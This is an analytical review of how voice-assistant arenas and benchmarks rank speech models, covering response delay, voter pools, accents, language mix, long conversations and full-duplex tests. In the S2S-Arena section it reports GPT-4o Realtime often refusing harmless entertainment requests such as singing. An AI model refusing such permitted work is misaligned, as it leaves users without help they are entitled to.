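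When Artificial Analysis reviewed calls in August, the preferred systems tended to respond quickly, but they also tended to sound more natural and produce fewer stray noises. Faster systems may therefore have won partly because they sounded better. The two settings of Gemini 3.1 offer a cleaner comparison because they use the same underlying model. The slower setting was only 15 points behind, enough to lose about 52% of battles.

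Even that comparison doesn't show that callers hardly mind a two-second wait, because Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on recorded reasoning questions, not during the arena's calls. A model that takes three seconds to start answering whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point might answer a question about swimming-pool hours almost at once.

The delay a caller hears can also be longer than the provider's figure. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports phone tests in which OpenAI's GPT-Live began its answer after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps. The median wait for the actual response at the other end of the line was 2.4 seconds, mostly because the audio took another 1.4 seconds to travel through OpenAI's service and back.

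An assistant that starts speaking early may still answer late. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes assistants that talk through a problem while working on it. On spoken maths questions, a version that reasoned silently left the user waiting for 12.8 seconds. Letting the model think aloud without limits removed most of that silence, so it would look fast if measured by time to first audio, but it kept talking for an average of 19.9 seconds after its answer was ready.

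### When a slower system wins

Two small studies suggest that people weigh speed against the quality of the answer. *RePlay* (Udupa, Kumar and Folmsbee, 2026) describes a system built for Disney that answers with pre-recorded lines and usually starts within 0.4 seconds. In a user study, people preferred it to a fast cascade with a small language model in 63% of ratings and preferred the cascade in 12%. Against a slower cascade with a stronger language model, the split was 46% to 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. If only speed mattered, the system's lead should have been larger against the slower cascade.

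In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), each participant talked to one of seven models for up to ten minutes and then rated it. GPT-4o Audio got the highest overall score, 4.98 out of 6, but also drew the most complaints about delay. Of the participants who criticised it, 38.6% mentioned slow replies, compared with 23.0% across all the models.

These percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast because they leave out people who had no complaints. The published figures imply that just under 30% of all GPT-4o Audio conversations led to a complaint about delay, still clearly more than the 18% for the seven models together. Gan and colleagues conclude that users tolerate delays for the sake of quality.

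The result shows that a slow model can win, but people might have rated GPT-4o Audio even higher if it had been faster. The study's software also caused part of the wait. It required two seconds of silence before treating the user's turn as finished, and it didn't let models start processing the speech while the user was still talking. Every model was therefore slow compared with a commercial voice assistant, which may have made differences in their speed less noticeable.

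Apart from the two Gemini settings, all this evidence comes from comparing systems that differ in much more than speed. An arena could measure the effect of speed directly by pairing a system with a copy of itself that waits an extra second before each reply. If people chose the faster copy 55% of the time, the arena would need about 780 battles to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. In the Speech Agent Arena, that would be around 65 hours of calls.

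### Is speed a bias or a quality?

Scale treats loading time as a distortion to control for in its text arena, and says that it releases voice replies together to stop speed from biasing votes. But people who use a voice assistant do have to wait for it, and a long silence on a phone call can make the caller wonder whether the line has gone dead. If an arena ignores delay, a developer can also let a model think for longer without the delay lowering its rating. StepAudio 3 Realtime answers 99.7% of Artificial Analysis' reasoning questions correctly but takes 8.8 seconds on average to start speaking. Voice Showdown would hold back the opposing model's reply until StepAudio's was ready, and users might blame both models for the delay.

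The best argument for Scale's approach is that delay often depends more on the servers than on the model. Scale runs the open-weight models itself, so their speed partly reflects the hardware Scale gives them. Gan and colleagues make a similar argument for not using OpenAI's and Google's faster real-time services, which would have mixed the effects of the companies' engineering with those of their models' abilities. A provider can also add servers later, but the votes cast before then stay in the ranking.

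In live conversation, speed seems to be part of an assistant's quality, so an arena that removes differences in speed measures something narrower than which assistant people would want. Voice Showdown's ratings estimate which reply people prefer once both have arrived. The Speech Agent Arena's ratings estimate which service people prefer as it ran on the day, including its voice, servers and default settings. A dental clinic that wants to buy a phone agent should give more weight to the Speech Agent Arena. A company that plans to run an open-weight model on its own hardware will learn more from Voice Showdown, because the company can measure the delay on that hardware itself.

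## How much does the ranking depend on who votes?

In a voice arena with live questions, the rater pool, meaning the people whose votes the arena counts, affects the ranking in two ways. Voters decide which answers win, as they do in a text arena, but they also supply the test recordings. Their accents, languages and background noise affect how hard it is for the models to answer well.

Listening tests avoid the second effect because listeners only judge recordings, so their own accents can't change what the agents say. Girard and colleagues accepted only native English speakers living in the US who reported no hearing difficulties and had an approval rate of at least 99% on Prolific. Other people might well prefer different voices.

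A strong accent or a noisy room can change the ranking only if it lowers some models' performance more than others'.

### Questions in one language, answers in another

Talk Arena's participants could speak any language, but they all lived in the United States, so the votes mostly measured performance in English. Li and colleagues say this puts models that aim to support several languages at a disadvantage. Typhoon's training data includes Thai and Qwen2-Audio's includes Chinese, and both models occasionally answered English speakers in those languages. A voter who can't read Thai will nearly always choose the other answer.

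Typhoon's loss of votes is partly fair, because replying in Thai to an English question is a real fault. But the voter pool included few people who could benefit from its Thai. Voters in Bangkok would have rewarded the same training that lost it votes in the United States.

Supporting several languages doesn't have to cause this fault. GPT-4o and Gemini are also multilingual, and Li and colleagues think the choice of voters may not have hurt them. On a test of identifying a recording's language, GPT-4o scored 73 out of 100 and Typhoon 36, where guessing would give 25. The order on this test only weakly resembles the order in the votes, though Li and colleagues consider the two similar. Typhoon came last in both, but the two systems that voters liked best came fourth and fifth of the six on the language test.

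Voice Showdown's pool is much broader, with more than 60 languages. Gosai and colleagues report that 65% of its battles are in English, and the rest include Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and Hindi. GPT Realtime 1.5 answers non-English prompts in English 20% of the time, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio. These mismatches are most common on prompts shorter than about eight seconds and occur often even in languages that the models officially support. When one user spoke a Nigerian language, GPT Realtime 1.5 misidentified it as incoherent speech and recommended mental health support.

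If every wrong-language answer loses, answering a fifth of prompts in the wrong language would cut an otherwise average model's win rate in those languages from 50% to 40%. Gosai and colleagues also report that GPT Realtime 1.5 wins less than half its battles in every non-English language. But the model has the lowest rating in its table, so this is weaker evidence of a language problem than it seems. With that rating, it should win about 36% of its battles if it meets each rival equally often. If 65% of those battles are in English and it won half of them, its win rate in the rest would have to be about 10%, so it probably loses most of its English battles too.

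An invented example shows how much the mix of languages can matter. Suppose a model wins 55% of its English battles against a rival and 35% of its battles in other languages. In a pool where 65% of battles are in English, its overall win rate is

0.65 × 55% + 0.35 × 35% = 48%.

In an English-only pool, the model wins 55% of its battles against its rival. The model would be rated 14 points below its rival in the first arena and 35 points above it in the second, English-only arena, although neither model has changed. The two models would be tied if 75% of battles were in English.

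### Noise and accents

Gosai and colleagues found about 12% more understanding failures in the noisiest quarter of Voice Showdown's speech-to-speech recordings. GPT Realtime 1.5 deteriorated about twice as much as the average model, and Gemini models were the most robust. A pool of voters in quieter places would therefore probably favour GPT Realtime 1.5. However, people in noisy places may also use worse microphones or speak different languages, so the noise may not have caused all the extra failures.

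To isolate each cause, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used simulated callers, in which a language model generates the words and a speech synthesiser speaks them. The callers phoned a shop's voice agent with 114 tasks, such as returning an order. The researchers then repeated the calls with background noise, or with a range of accents instead of American ones. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

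| Condition | Google (Gemini Live 2.5 Flash) | OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-1.5) | xAI (Grok Voice Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Noise, varied accents and interruptions | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise lowered each agent's score by two to four percentage points, allowing for rounding, so the order did not change. Accents lowered the score of Google's agent by one point, OpenAI's by 11 and xAI's by 18, which moved xAI from second place to third.

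If callers always preferred an agent that completed the task to one that failed, and otherwise chose at random, this change would move xAI from about 10 rating points ahead of Google to about 49 behind. That is probably an upper limit, since callers don't always notice a failure. The 18-point loss may also be partly luck, because each figure has a margin of error of around nine points. xAI did better in the last row, which also includes the accents, than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues call their accent results "indicative rather than definitive" because a synthesiser produced the voices.

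*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) found much more even losses in a larger experiment. A synthesiser spoke each of 120 texts in 24 voices and four emotional styles. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents. The models answered a comprehension question about each recording, giving 11,520 trials per model.

| Accent | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
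|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% correct | 94.6% correct |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made nearly twice as many errors with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the General American ones. Accuracy also varied between age bands, by 3.2 points for GPT-Realtime-2 and 2.5 for Gemini. These gaps are a real disadvantage for the people affected, but they would barely alter the ranking. Gemini's lead in accuracy is 0.8 points with American voices and 1.7 with Mandarin-accented ones, a difference worth about three rating points under the same assumption about how people vote.

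All the voices came from one Google synthesiser, which Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge may have distorted the accents. They argue that the gap isn't specific to Google's models, because OpenAI's model also shows it. But if the synthesiser speaks less clearly in a Mandarin accent, any model would make more mistakes. They reduced this risk by transcribing the recordings and redoing those with too many errors.

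### The same question can get a different answer

A model may understand two speakers equally well and still answer them differently. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Voice Behind the Words* with 40 questions on subjects such as renting a flat or negotiating a raise. They used voice cloning to produce each question in six English accents, with one male and one female voice per accent, with and without hesitations. Three models each answered all 960 recordings.

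An AI judge scored the 2,880 replies for helpfulness from one to five without knowing who had asked, and its scores showed no significant difference between accents overall. Human raters were more sensitive. Eighteen people, who also didn't know the speaker's accent, read sets of four replies and picked the most and least helpful. The researchers used a version of Bradley–Terry for rankings and estimated strengths 0.57 lower for replies to Eastern European voices than for replies to American ones, and 0.47 lower for replies to Chinese voices. At the first of these gaps, people would choose the reply to the Eastern European voice over the reply to the American one about 36% of the time. Replies to Indian voices ranked highest.

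Mishearing explains little of this for Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci, which transcribed all six accents about equally well. The third model, LFM2-Audio, made far more transcription errors, and its helpfulness scores also varied more by accent. The AI judge's average score for LFM2-Audio differed by 0.59 points between its best and worst accents, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. Changing the mix of accents among voters could therefore change the gap between LFM2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni even if the voters' tastes stayed the same.

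The evidence about accents is weaker than the significance tests suggest. With only two voices per accent, something peculiar to one speaker could look like an effect of accent. The 420 human rankings also came from only 18 people, so they aren't fully independent.

Different measures can even give opposite results. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the same three models' replies matched the topic of the question. LFM2-Audio's replies stayed closer to the topic for the Eastern European woman than for the man, but they were 18 words shorter on average. Replies to Eastern European women also received the AI judge's lowest helpfulness scores of any group.

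*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problems of synthetic accents by using real recordings of 91 actors, who had all recorded the same 12 neutral sentences. It asked 12 models to suggest hobbies for each speaker, among other tasks, and scored the difference between the suggestions for men and women from 0 (the same mix) to 100 (nothing in common). The average was 14 for hobbies but only about 2 for assessing a job candidate. The most extreme model scored 46 on hobbies. With two groups, that score means 54% of the distributions still overlap, though Lin and colleagues describe it as barely any overlap. That model more often suggested baking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men.

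All 12 models gave detectably different hobbies to men and women. Six of them also gave detectably different hobbies to speakers with different first languages, in a test with 406 people who had learned English as a second language and read the same paragraph.

These tasks probably exaggerate how much the voice matters in ordinary use, because a model that must suggest hobbies after hearing one neutral sentence has little information except the voice. When the words contain clues, models rely on those. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu and Mitra, 2026) combined male and female voices with stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral passages, and asked five speech-to-speech models to state the speaker's gender. Every model followed the words rather than the voice. When the two conflicted, the worst model was wrong 90% of the time.

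None of these experiments measured votes in an arena, but they suggest that two people with the same tastes could ask the same question in different voices, receive different answers and vote differently. If an arena recruited mostly people with American accents, its votes would not show this effect, and its ranking would favour any model that handles only those accents well.

### How much do tastes differ?

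The best evidence on voters' tastes concerns text. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, an evaluation by Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. The researchers divided the participants into 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Everyone typed, so accents and noise did not affect the votes.

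The ranking depended most on voters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

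Some of this movement must be due to chance. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so a typical model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 of them. With so few, closely matched models could easily swap several places. The study's statistical model reduces this noise by combining information across groups. Noise should also affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so the larger differences by age are probably real.

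Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a voice arena. Age might matter more there than in text, since Shamsaie and Modarressi found that model accuracy also varies with how old the speaker sounds. An arena with mostly young voters would then miss both older people's preferences and the errors models make with older voices.

### Paid participants, volunteers and everyday users

An arena that pays participants can choose who takes part. HUMAINE, for example, recruited separately for each of its groups. But the breadth of a paid pool depends on whom the organisers recruit, and Artificial Analysis' announcement of the Speech Agent Arena doesn't break down the arena's participants by accent or country.

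Assigning a task doesn't remove the effect of accent either. In Artificial Analysis' dental example, the caller still has to give a name and the member number "BD 4471 92". Ray and colleagues found that calls broke down most often on names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

Volunteers cost less, but the organisers can't control who joins. HUMAINE criticises Chatbot Arena for relying on anonymous, self-selected visitors. A voice arena can detect which language a volunteer is speaking from the recording, but it can't reliably determine their age or first language. Unless the organisers ask for these details, they can't later correct for an unusual mix of ages or first languages.

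Voice Showdown's recordings are more realistic than those of people paid to invent questions, because its users vote in their own chats, with the languages, microphones and background noise of everyday use. Its voters are still not a sample of all voice-assistant users. They include Scale's annotators, who may notice different faults from other users. The mix of languages can also change as the app attracts new users, which could change a model's rating even if the model stays the same.

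People who take part in a conversation may also judge it differently from onlookers. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, 24 participants read questions aloud, and software changed the accent or gender of some participants' voices. Another 19 people only listened to recorded conversations. Participants with changed voices rated their trust in harmless replies about half a point higher on a five-point scale than onlookers did. The groups were small and made up of different people, and if voters trust both models' replies more, the winner may stay the same. Still, an arena that uses prepared recordings can't assume that its voters would choose the same way in their own conversations.

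### Quotas, weights and separate rankings

The simplest remedy is to set a quota for each group, but this is expensive. HUMAINE collected about 24,000 comparisons, each taking around 15 minutes at £9 an hour, or roughly £54,000 before fees. Quotas also balance only the characteristics that organisers choose. In Anand and colleagues' comparison of speech synthesisers, the 1,915 raters were native speakers of ten Indian languages, but 94% were 40 or younger. If age affects votes on speech as it does votes on text, a pool like this could cover the languages well and still give an unrepresentative ranking.

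Reweighting takes less work because it uses votes the arena already has. If a group makes up a share *p* of the pool and *t* of the target population, each of its votes gets a weight of *t*/*p*. Suppose an organiser wants the invented model's win rate for a population that speaks English in 20% of battles. Each English vote gets a weight of 0.20/0.65, or 0.31, and each other vote gets 0.80/0.35, or 2.29. The model's win rate falls from 48% to 39%.

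The cost is precision, since a few heavily weighted votes now have more influence. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative is

*n* / (Σ *t*²/*p*),

where *n* is the actual number of votes and the sum runs over the groups. In this example, 1,000 votes are worth only about 530. Aiming for an even split between English and other languages would be much cheaper, with 1,000 votes worth about 910.

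HUMAINE uses a more elaborate version. Its fit gives each model an overall strength θ and an adjustment *u* for each group, and then calculates the strength for the whole population. Leaving out a scaling constant, this is

θ(population) = θ + Σ *w* × *u*,

where *w* is each group's share in the census. The fit pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, so that a few odd votes from a small group don't produce an extreme ranking. This also means that it can understate a real difference in a group with little data.

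Neither method can help if a group is missing. Talk Arena's votes can't be reweighted to represent people in Thailand, because nobody there voted. Thai speakers in the US may differ from those in Thailand in accent and in how often they mix languages. Organisers must also choose a target population, and the census is a doubtful choice for voice assistants if older people use them less. The makers of an assistant for older people would reasonably choose different weights from the makers of a language-learning app.

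Separate rankings avoid that choice by letting readers look up their own group. They would be especially useful where the order changes between groups. In Anand and colleagues' study, Google's synthesiser came first in nine of the ten languages and roughly tied with ElevenLabs' in Marathi, but the order of the three systems behind Google's varied. The combined ranking would mostly have been enough for readers who wanted only the best system, but those choosing among the next three would have needed the ranking for their language.

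Anand and colleagues found that an overall order usually became stable with 100 to 200 raters, though small gaps between systems remained uncertain. At the study's average of about 63 comparisons per person, that is roughly 6,000 to 13,000 comparisons. Each separate ranking would need a similar number of its own comparisons.

Spoken conversations make this much more expensive. At launch, the leading model in Artificial Analysis' arena had an interval of ±30 points from 768 battles. Splitting those battles evenly among ten languages would widen the interval to about ±95, too wide to publish under the company's own rule. Keeping it at ±30 in every language would take around 80,000 battles for 21 models, or about 6,700 hours of calls. Voice Showdown's votes cost less to collect, but a model with 2,500 battles would have only about 25 in a language that accounts for 1% of them, so its win rate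 in that language would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

A practical compromise is to publish separate rankings for the few most common languages and use a pooled fit like HUMAINE's for the rest, with intervals that reflect how little data each of those languages has. To test why two languages produce different rankings, an arena could also have bilingual voters ask the same question in both languages, in random order, and vote each time. Each voter's general tastes would stay the same, so a consistent change in the winner would point to how the models handle each language.

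## What do short questions and single exchanges leave untested?

When voters choose their own questions, their votes compare models only on what they think to ask. Li and colleagues listened to 100 randomly chosen recordings from Talk Arena and sorted them by hand. Half were requests for knowledge ("What is galaxy?"), 17% were requests for advice, 16% were chat ("Good morning, how are you?") and 10% were tasks, such as summarising a novel. People rarely asked about mathematics or programming, probably because formulas and code are awkward to say aloud.

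Li and colleagues also conclude that in 77% of use, people spoke mainly because it was efficient, and their voice added nothing essential to the words. This figure matches the combined share of questions about knowledge, advice and tasks, so it seems to be based on the questions' topics rather than on a check of whether each speaker's tone mattered. Including advice is doubtful, because the researchers also write that emotional understanding is crucial when someone asks for advice. A person wondering whether to leave a job, for example, may sound excited or exhausted. Without advice, the share falls to 60%. With only 100 recordings, either figure could be off by eight to ten points.

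Voice Showdown's users chat more: Gosai and colleagues classify 40% of prompts as chitchat and 33% as open questions, while each type of technical task makes up less than 3%. The median prompt lasts 11 seconds, and three-quarters are under 20 seconds. Battles exclude greetings and prompts under five seconds, so the typical prompt in the app must be even shorter.

### Why plain questions favour a cascade

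Someone who asks what a galaxy is wants much the same answer whether they sound bored or curious, so the system with the better language model will probably win the vote.

Even a large advantage in hearing tone may not show in a model's overall win rate if few battles depend on tone. Suppose an end-to-end model wins 70% of its battles against a cascade when tone matters and 45% when it doesn't. If tone matters in one battle in ten, the end-to-end model wins 47.5% overall and ranks below the cascade. The two would tie only if tone mattered in 20% of battles.

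The advantage also becomes much harder to detect. If the two models were equally good on all other questions, the end-to-end model would win 52% of battles overall, and an arena would need about 4,900 battles for an 80% chance of detecting its lead. If the arena used only questions where tone matters, about 50 battles would be enough.

Talk Arena also stopped after one question and one answer. Li and colleagues expect people to use assistants differently once they know them better, and to speak to them more naturally and with more emotion. They therefore suspect that their ranking places GPT-4o and Gemini too low, because OpenAI and Google designed these models for long-term use. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with single exchanges.

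### What changes later in a conversation

More than half of Voice Showdown's battles take place after the first turn, and some after the twentieth. Gosai and colleagues report that poor content accounts for 23% of speech-to-speech failures at turn 1 and 43% from turn 11 onwards, when it becomes the main reason for losing. Most models win less often as conversations get longer, but the two GPT Realtime models win slightly more often.

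Neither result shows that assistants give worse answers in long conversations. The 43% is poor content's share of the faults that users mark in losing replies. If models mishear people less often in later turns, that share will rise even if the answers are as good as before. For example, if 23 of 100 marked faults at turn 1 are for content, and the other 77 fall to 30 while the content faults stay at 23, content's share rises to 43%.

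Win rates only compare models with each other. If ties count as half a win, the average win rate over all battles is always 50%, so some models must rise when others fall. If all six speech-to-speech models appeared equally often, four of them couldn't fall far while the other two rose only slightly. The mix of opponents may also change. If people with a weak assistant give up early, later battles will more often pair strong models with each other, and those models' win rates will move towards 50%.

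Users whose assistant keeps mishearing them have a reason to stop before turn 11, so those who continue probably have clearer recordings, better-supported languages or more patience than other users. They may also be discussing different things, since few factual questions need eleven turns. Prompt length could also explain part of the pattern. Mishearing accounts for 38% of failures on prompts under 10 seconds, while poor content is the most common failure, at 31%, on prompts over 40 seconds. If people speak for longer as a conversation develops, some of the apparent effect of conversation depth is due to prompt length.

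VentureBeat reported that users continue with the model they voted for. If so, votes also affect which models remain in use later in a conversation. Fewer than 5% of prompts start a battle, so up to about 40% of conversations would include one in the first ten turns. Some models in use at turn 11 would then be there because they had already won a battle.

Scale could reduce these problems by comparing early and late battles only within conversations that lasted at least eleven turns. Both sets of votes would then come from the same kinds of people with the same microphones.

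Even at turn 11, the opponent joins a conversation that another model has conducted until then. The vote tests whether the opponent can continue that conversation, but not whether it would have kept the user interested for the first ten turns.

A scored test can measure, without votes, how well models handle long conversations. Scale Labs built Audio MultiChallenge from 452 conversations with 47 speakers. It tests whether a model's replies use earlier details, keep following instructions, stay consistent and correctly interpret speakers who correct themselves mid-sentence. The best model in the original tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a pass rate of 54.65%. That score is more direct evidence of difficulty with long conversations than a falling win rate, though newer models may do better.

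### Ten minutes with one model

In the HUMANS study, Gan and colleagues had 776 people in the United States each talk to one of seven models for up to ten minutes, typically 15 to 25 turns. A fifth of the conversations were free chat, two-fifths had a goal such as planning a week of meals and exercise, and two-fifths required actions such as booking a flight. Participants then scored the model from 1 to 6 overall and on four specific qualities, including naturalness.

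Only two of the models produced their own speech. The researchers gave the others the same separate synthesiser.

| Model | Produced its own speech? | Overall score | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | Yes | 4.98 | 4.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o mini, in a cascade | No | 4.51 | 4.13 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | No | 4.21 | 4.00 |
| Voxtral Small | No | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | Yes | 3.69 | 3.55 |
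| Ultravox | No | 3.34 | 3.06 |

Raters in this study scored each model on its own instead of comparing two. Because the researchers assigned models at random, they could compare average scores even though every conversation went differently. However, raters' differing standards added noise to the scores. Gemini's lead of about 0.15 over the cascade could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of that size, the researchers would need about 1,000 conversations with each model, compared with the roughly 110 they had.

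GPT-4o and Gemini came first and second, which fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that Talk Arena underrated them. But the model versions and their rivals were different from those in Talk Arena, and people heard the answers instead of reading them. Any of these changes could have raised the two models' rankings, even without the longer conversations.

Of the 741 people who left comments, 621 complained about something. An AI model sorted the complaints into categories, and a complaint could belong to several. The most common was a robotic or unnatural way of speaking (42.8%), followed by failure to carry out the task (23.7%) and slow replies. Overly long answers came up in 17.2%, and poor speech recognition in only 8.7%. All the participants were native English speakers, which probably helps explain why mishearing was much less of a problem than in Voice Showdown.

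Across the 776 conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how effectively the assistant helped with the task and at 0.63 with how natural it seemed. Gan and colleagues conclude that people put function ahead of naturalness. Someone can find a voice robotic and still be happy with the help they got.

However, the study's design probably strengthened this result, because four-fifths of the conversations had a set goal and participants could earn an extra dollar for completing it. Naturalness might matter more in free chat, but Gan and colleagues didn't report correlations for free chat separately.

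### Prompts written to test the voice

People rarely ask questions that depend on their tone of voice, so some researchers write such questions themselves. *S2S-Arena* includes 1,243 recorded prompts at four levels.

| Level | What the model must do | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand the words | A user asks what could be causing a headache | 81 |
| 2 | Also take account of how the user sounds | A child asks how to plan a rainy day | 329 |
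| 3 | Speak in the way the user requests | A user asks for a tongue twister at three speeds | 475 |
| 4 | Notice how the user sounds and respond in a suitable voice | A cheerful user asks for a message in Chinese, which should sound cheerful too | 358 |

The main ranking covers ten systems and 1,001 comparisons, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of people. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni (1246), OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime (1239) and ByteDance's Doubao (1232) were nearly tied at the top. FunAudioLLM, a cascade, came fifth with 1088. The next table gives separate ratings by level for these four and for LLaMA-Omni, the best academic system.

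| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1064 | 1199 | 1242 | 1071 |
| Doubao | 1030 | 1164 | 1148 | 1206 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 1072 | 1109 | 1136 | 1123 |
| FunAudioLLM (cascade) | 958 | 1013 | 1056 | 1087 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 978 | 965 | 920 | 942 |

The researchers conclude that the gap between commercial and academic systems widens as the prompts get harder. The rating method may explain part of this. The main ranking used 950 of the prompts, of which only 49 were at level 1. If the comparisons covered the prompts evenly, each system had about ten comparisons at that level. Every system starts at 1000, and one that won all ten against average opponents would gain only about 130 points under the study's Elo formula. The level 1 ratings would therefore be close together even if the systems' abilities were far apart.

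FunAudioLLM's result is still surprising, because it is a cascade and should struggle most when tone matters. It ranked eighth of ten at level 1 but fourth at level 4, ahead of GPT-4o Realtime. The level 1 result rests on few comparisons, but the level 4 rating doesn't suggest that a cascade is at a particular disadvantage there. A cascade can pass labels such as "child" or "cheerful" to the language model along with the words, and its synthesiser may be more expressive than an end-to-end model's own voice.

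In a smaller pilot, 19 human annotators made 432 comparisons of six systems. GPT-4o Realtime scored highest, with 1365. A cascade that combined Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser came second with 1207, and the three open end-to-end models scored between 714 and 849. At these scores, GPT-4o Realtime would be expected to beat the cascade 71% of the time. GPT-4o Realtime fell behind the cascade on entertainment, such as singing or imitating natural sounds, because it often refused to try.

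### Prepared conversations of several turns

For *MTalk-Bench*, researchers wrote conversations of several turns and had people record the user's lines. Some conversations depend only on the words, while others require the model to respond to or produce a particular tone, or to notice a background sound. After filtering, the researchers kept 1,602 human votes on ten models and on replies recorded by people.

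| System | Words | Tone | Background sound | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1058 | 1054 | 1034 | 1049 |
| Doubao | 1023 | 1038 | 1049 | 1037 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1007 | 1044 | 1051 | 1034 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1041 | 1029 | 1020 | 1030 |
| Human replies | 1005 | 981 | 1034 | 1006 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1010 | 1011 | 982 | 1001 |

The other five models scored between 938 and 993 overall. The first four systems are only 19 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The researchers warn that only large gaps are reliable. Voters also had to judge a particular ability, so a vote for a model does not necessarily mean the voter would rather use it.

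Scores for separate turns suggest a weakness that first-turn battles would miss. All ten models gave worse answers on the second turn than on the first, though seven recovered at least slightly on the third. Qwen-Omni-Turbo, for example, scored 82.1, then 74.3, then 75.8. The researchers think models have trouble taking in the earlier conversation. Harder second questions could also explain the drop, but the human replies didn't get worse.

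These conversations are still less demanding than real ones because the user's lines were prepared in advance, so the user couldn't object to a bad first answer or ask what it meant.

### Do cascades keep their advantage?

Talk Arena's voters liked a cascade best, but no cascade came first in HUMANS or S2S-Arena. Because the systems used different language models, the most informative comparisons are between a cascade and an end-to-end system from the same model family.

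Two comparisons of a cascade with an end-to-end version of the same model gave opposite results. In HUMANS, GPT-4o mini scored 4.51 in a cascade and 3.69 in its end-to-end version. In the S2S-Arena pilot, GPT-4o did better in its end-to-end version. One likely reason is that GPT-4o mini's own speech was unreliable. Of the people who complained about the end-to-end version, 30.9% mentioned an inconsistent voice or language, compared with 6.2% for the cascade. The S2S-Arena prompts also gave an end-to-end model more chance to benefit from hearing tone.

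MTalk-Bench included no full cascade, but its winner, Step-Audio-Chat, uses part of that design: it converts the earlier conversation into text. The researchers think this helped because text takes up less of the model's limited context than audio. Step-Audio-Chat is also very large, at 130 billion parameters, so its size may be the real reason it won.

A cascade with a strong language model and a good synthesiser therefore seems to remain competitive in longer conversations, and even on some prompts about tone. This evidence all comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and end-to-end speech may have become more reliable since.

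### When both sides can talk at once

The software in HUMANS waited for two seconds of silence before answering. People don't normally do this. They interrupt, finish each other's sentences and say "mm-hm" while the other person continues. A system that can listen while it speaks is called full-duplex. Sweezy (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* that OpenAI brought full-duplex conversation to ChatGPT with GPT-Live in July 2026.

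A side-by-side battle, however, needs one recording that both models can answer. Suppose one model is describing Tuesday's flights and the user interrupts with "No, Thursday." If the other model had started with Thursday's flights, the user wouldn't have said this, so playing that model the same recording makes little sense. The user also can't talk to both models at once. And sometimes a model should respond to a sound from the user by continuing to talk, which leaves no separate reply to compare.

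OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agent evaluation* describes the technical side of the same difficulty. GPT-Live needs a continuous stream of audio, so test software can't pause between exchanges, and developers can only work out afterwards where one turn ended and the next began.

Gosai and colleagues plan to add full-duplex conversation to Voice Showdown with a ranking method that goes "beyond pairwise comparisons", but they haven't described it. In Scale's launch post, they point out that existing tests of such conversations rely on scripts and automated scores instead of human preference.

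Full-Duplex-Bench, one of these scripted tests, plays a user's recorded speech to the system and measures whether the system starts talking at the right moments (*An LLM Is All You Need*, 2026). The system should stay quiet when the user merely pauses, but respond when the user finishes or interrupts. A later version adds other people's voices and measures how quickly the system stops talking.

For *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026), professional actors performed the scripts so that interruptions would come at natural rather than random points. The tests include users who change the subject or ask for something again, and speech meant for somebody else, which the system should ignore. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) turned this material into a benchmark with a public leaderboard.

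A system can get a perfect score for handling interruptions by falling silent whenever it hears a voice, but it will then also stop at every "mm-hm". *Same Words, Different Actions* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Chinese by placing the same overlapping words in two conversations, one where the system should stop and one where it should continue. Three of the four systems continued in less than 13% of the cases where they should have, and they got both conversations in a pair right at most 4% of the time.

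Researchers can also ask people to judge scripted interruptions. For *DiffuPlex* (2026), crowd workers heard recordings of the same user interrupting different assistants and rated each conversation's naturalness from 1 to 5. One recording in each set of six had a silent assistant, presumably to catch raters who weren't paying attention. This method adds human opinion, but the raters only listened to the conversations, and the user's recorded speech couldn't adapt to what each assistant did.

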